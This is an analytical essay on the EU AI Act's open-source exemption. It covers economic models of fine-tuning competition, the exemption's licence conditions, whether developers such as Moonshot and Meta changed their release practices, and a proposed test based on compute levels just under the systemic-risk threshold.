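When computing costs are low, firms do a lot of fine-tuning, but price competition makes much of it not worth doing. Prices fall by 0.22 but quality falls by 0.33, so consumers lose 23% of their gain. When computing costs are high, there is little fine-tuning to lose, and consumers gain 23%. A price rule that helps consumers today could therefore start to hurt them as computing gets cheaper. Computing subsidies are worth their cost only when computing costs are low.

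The two downstream firms earn more in the low-cost case, even though they compete harder, because they spend less on preparing data and the provider cuts its fine-tuning price from 0.20 to 0.03 to encourage them to use more of it. By contrast, Qian and colleagues found that quality competition always benefits consumers and the provider but always reduces the downstream firms' profits, so firms like Harvey might oppose a rule that helps their customers.

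These results apply to closed models. If the two firms could download the weights, they could fine-tune them on any computers they chose, and the developer could not influence how much data they used by charging a fee for fine-tuning. Harvey fits the example less well now that it also uses Tenet.

### How the Act differs from these models

Qiu and colleagues describe the basic incentive correctly. A regulator defines open source, developers know the definition before they release a model, and those that meet it avoid a cost. But under the Act that cost is small. Even if the two sets of documents and a European representative cost $1 million a year, that would be a third of 1% of Moonshot's recurring revenue. Qiu and colleagues also treat the penalty on closed developers as pure waste, though part of it pays for documentation that downstream firms can use.

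The Act's condition on making money is a bigger difference. In the paper's most attractive example, where both firms gain, the generalist releases a model that is 60% open and still collects 39% of the product's revenue. A developer that charged for its model this way would probably lose the Act's exemption.

The Act's exemption depends on both what a developer publishes and the terms of the licence. A developer that publishes its weights, code and data but charges large companies does not qualify, while one that publishes only weights and basic information under Apache 2.0 can. Developers of the most capable models, those above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, have the same duties whether or not they publish, so the exemption gives them no reason to release those models openly.

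### Has the exemption changed anyone's decision?

Neither paper measures the effect of the Act. Qiu and colleagues compare their predictions with real releases and find that more capable models tend to be less open. The releases they date all came before August 2025, when the duties began, so the exemption cannot have caused this pattern.

Moonshot and Meta, two of the best-known developers, do not seem to have changed their licences to qualify for the exemption. Moonshot made its terms stricter between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence in October 2026. If those models are above the systemic-risk threshold, however, the exemption would not have applied to them under any licence. Meta released the smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 eight days after the Commission's power to impose fines began. That timing is consistent with a response to the EU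 rules, but Meta's stated reason was competition with China.

Any effect may also take time to appear, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that regulators have mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expect those to intensify. A developer that expects regulators to talk to it before fining it has less reason to redesign its licence.

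The line at 10^25 operations offers a fairly good way to test whether developers value the exemption. If they do, unusually many models with Apache or MIT licences should have used slightly less computing than that, and closed models should show no similar cluster. For downstream firms, the equivalent test is whether adaptations use just under a third of the original model's computing. Researchers would have to look at firms that train on something like Cursor's scale, because the claims company is 50,000 times below the threshold.
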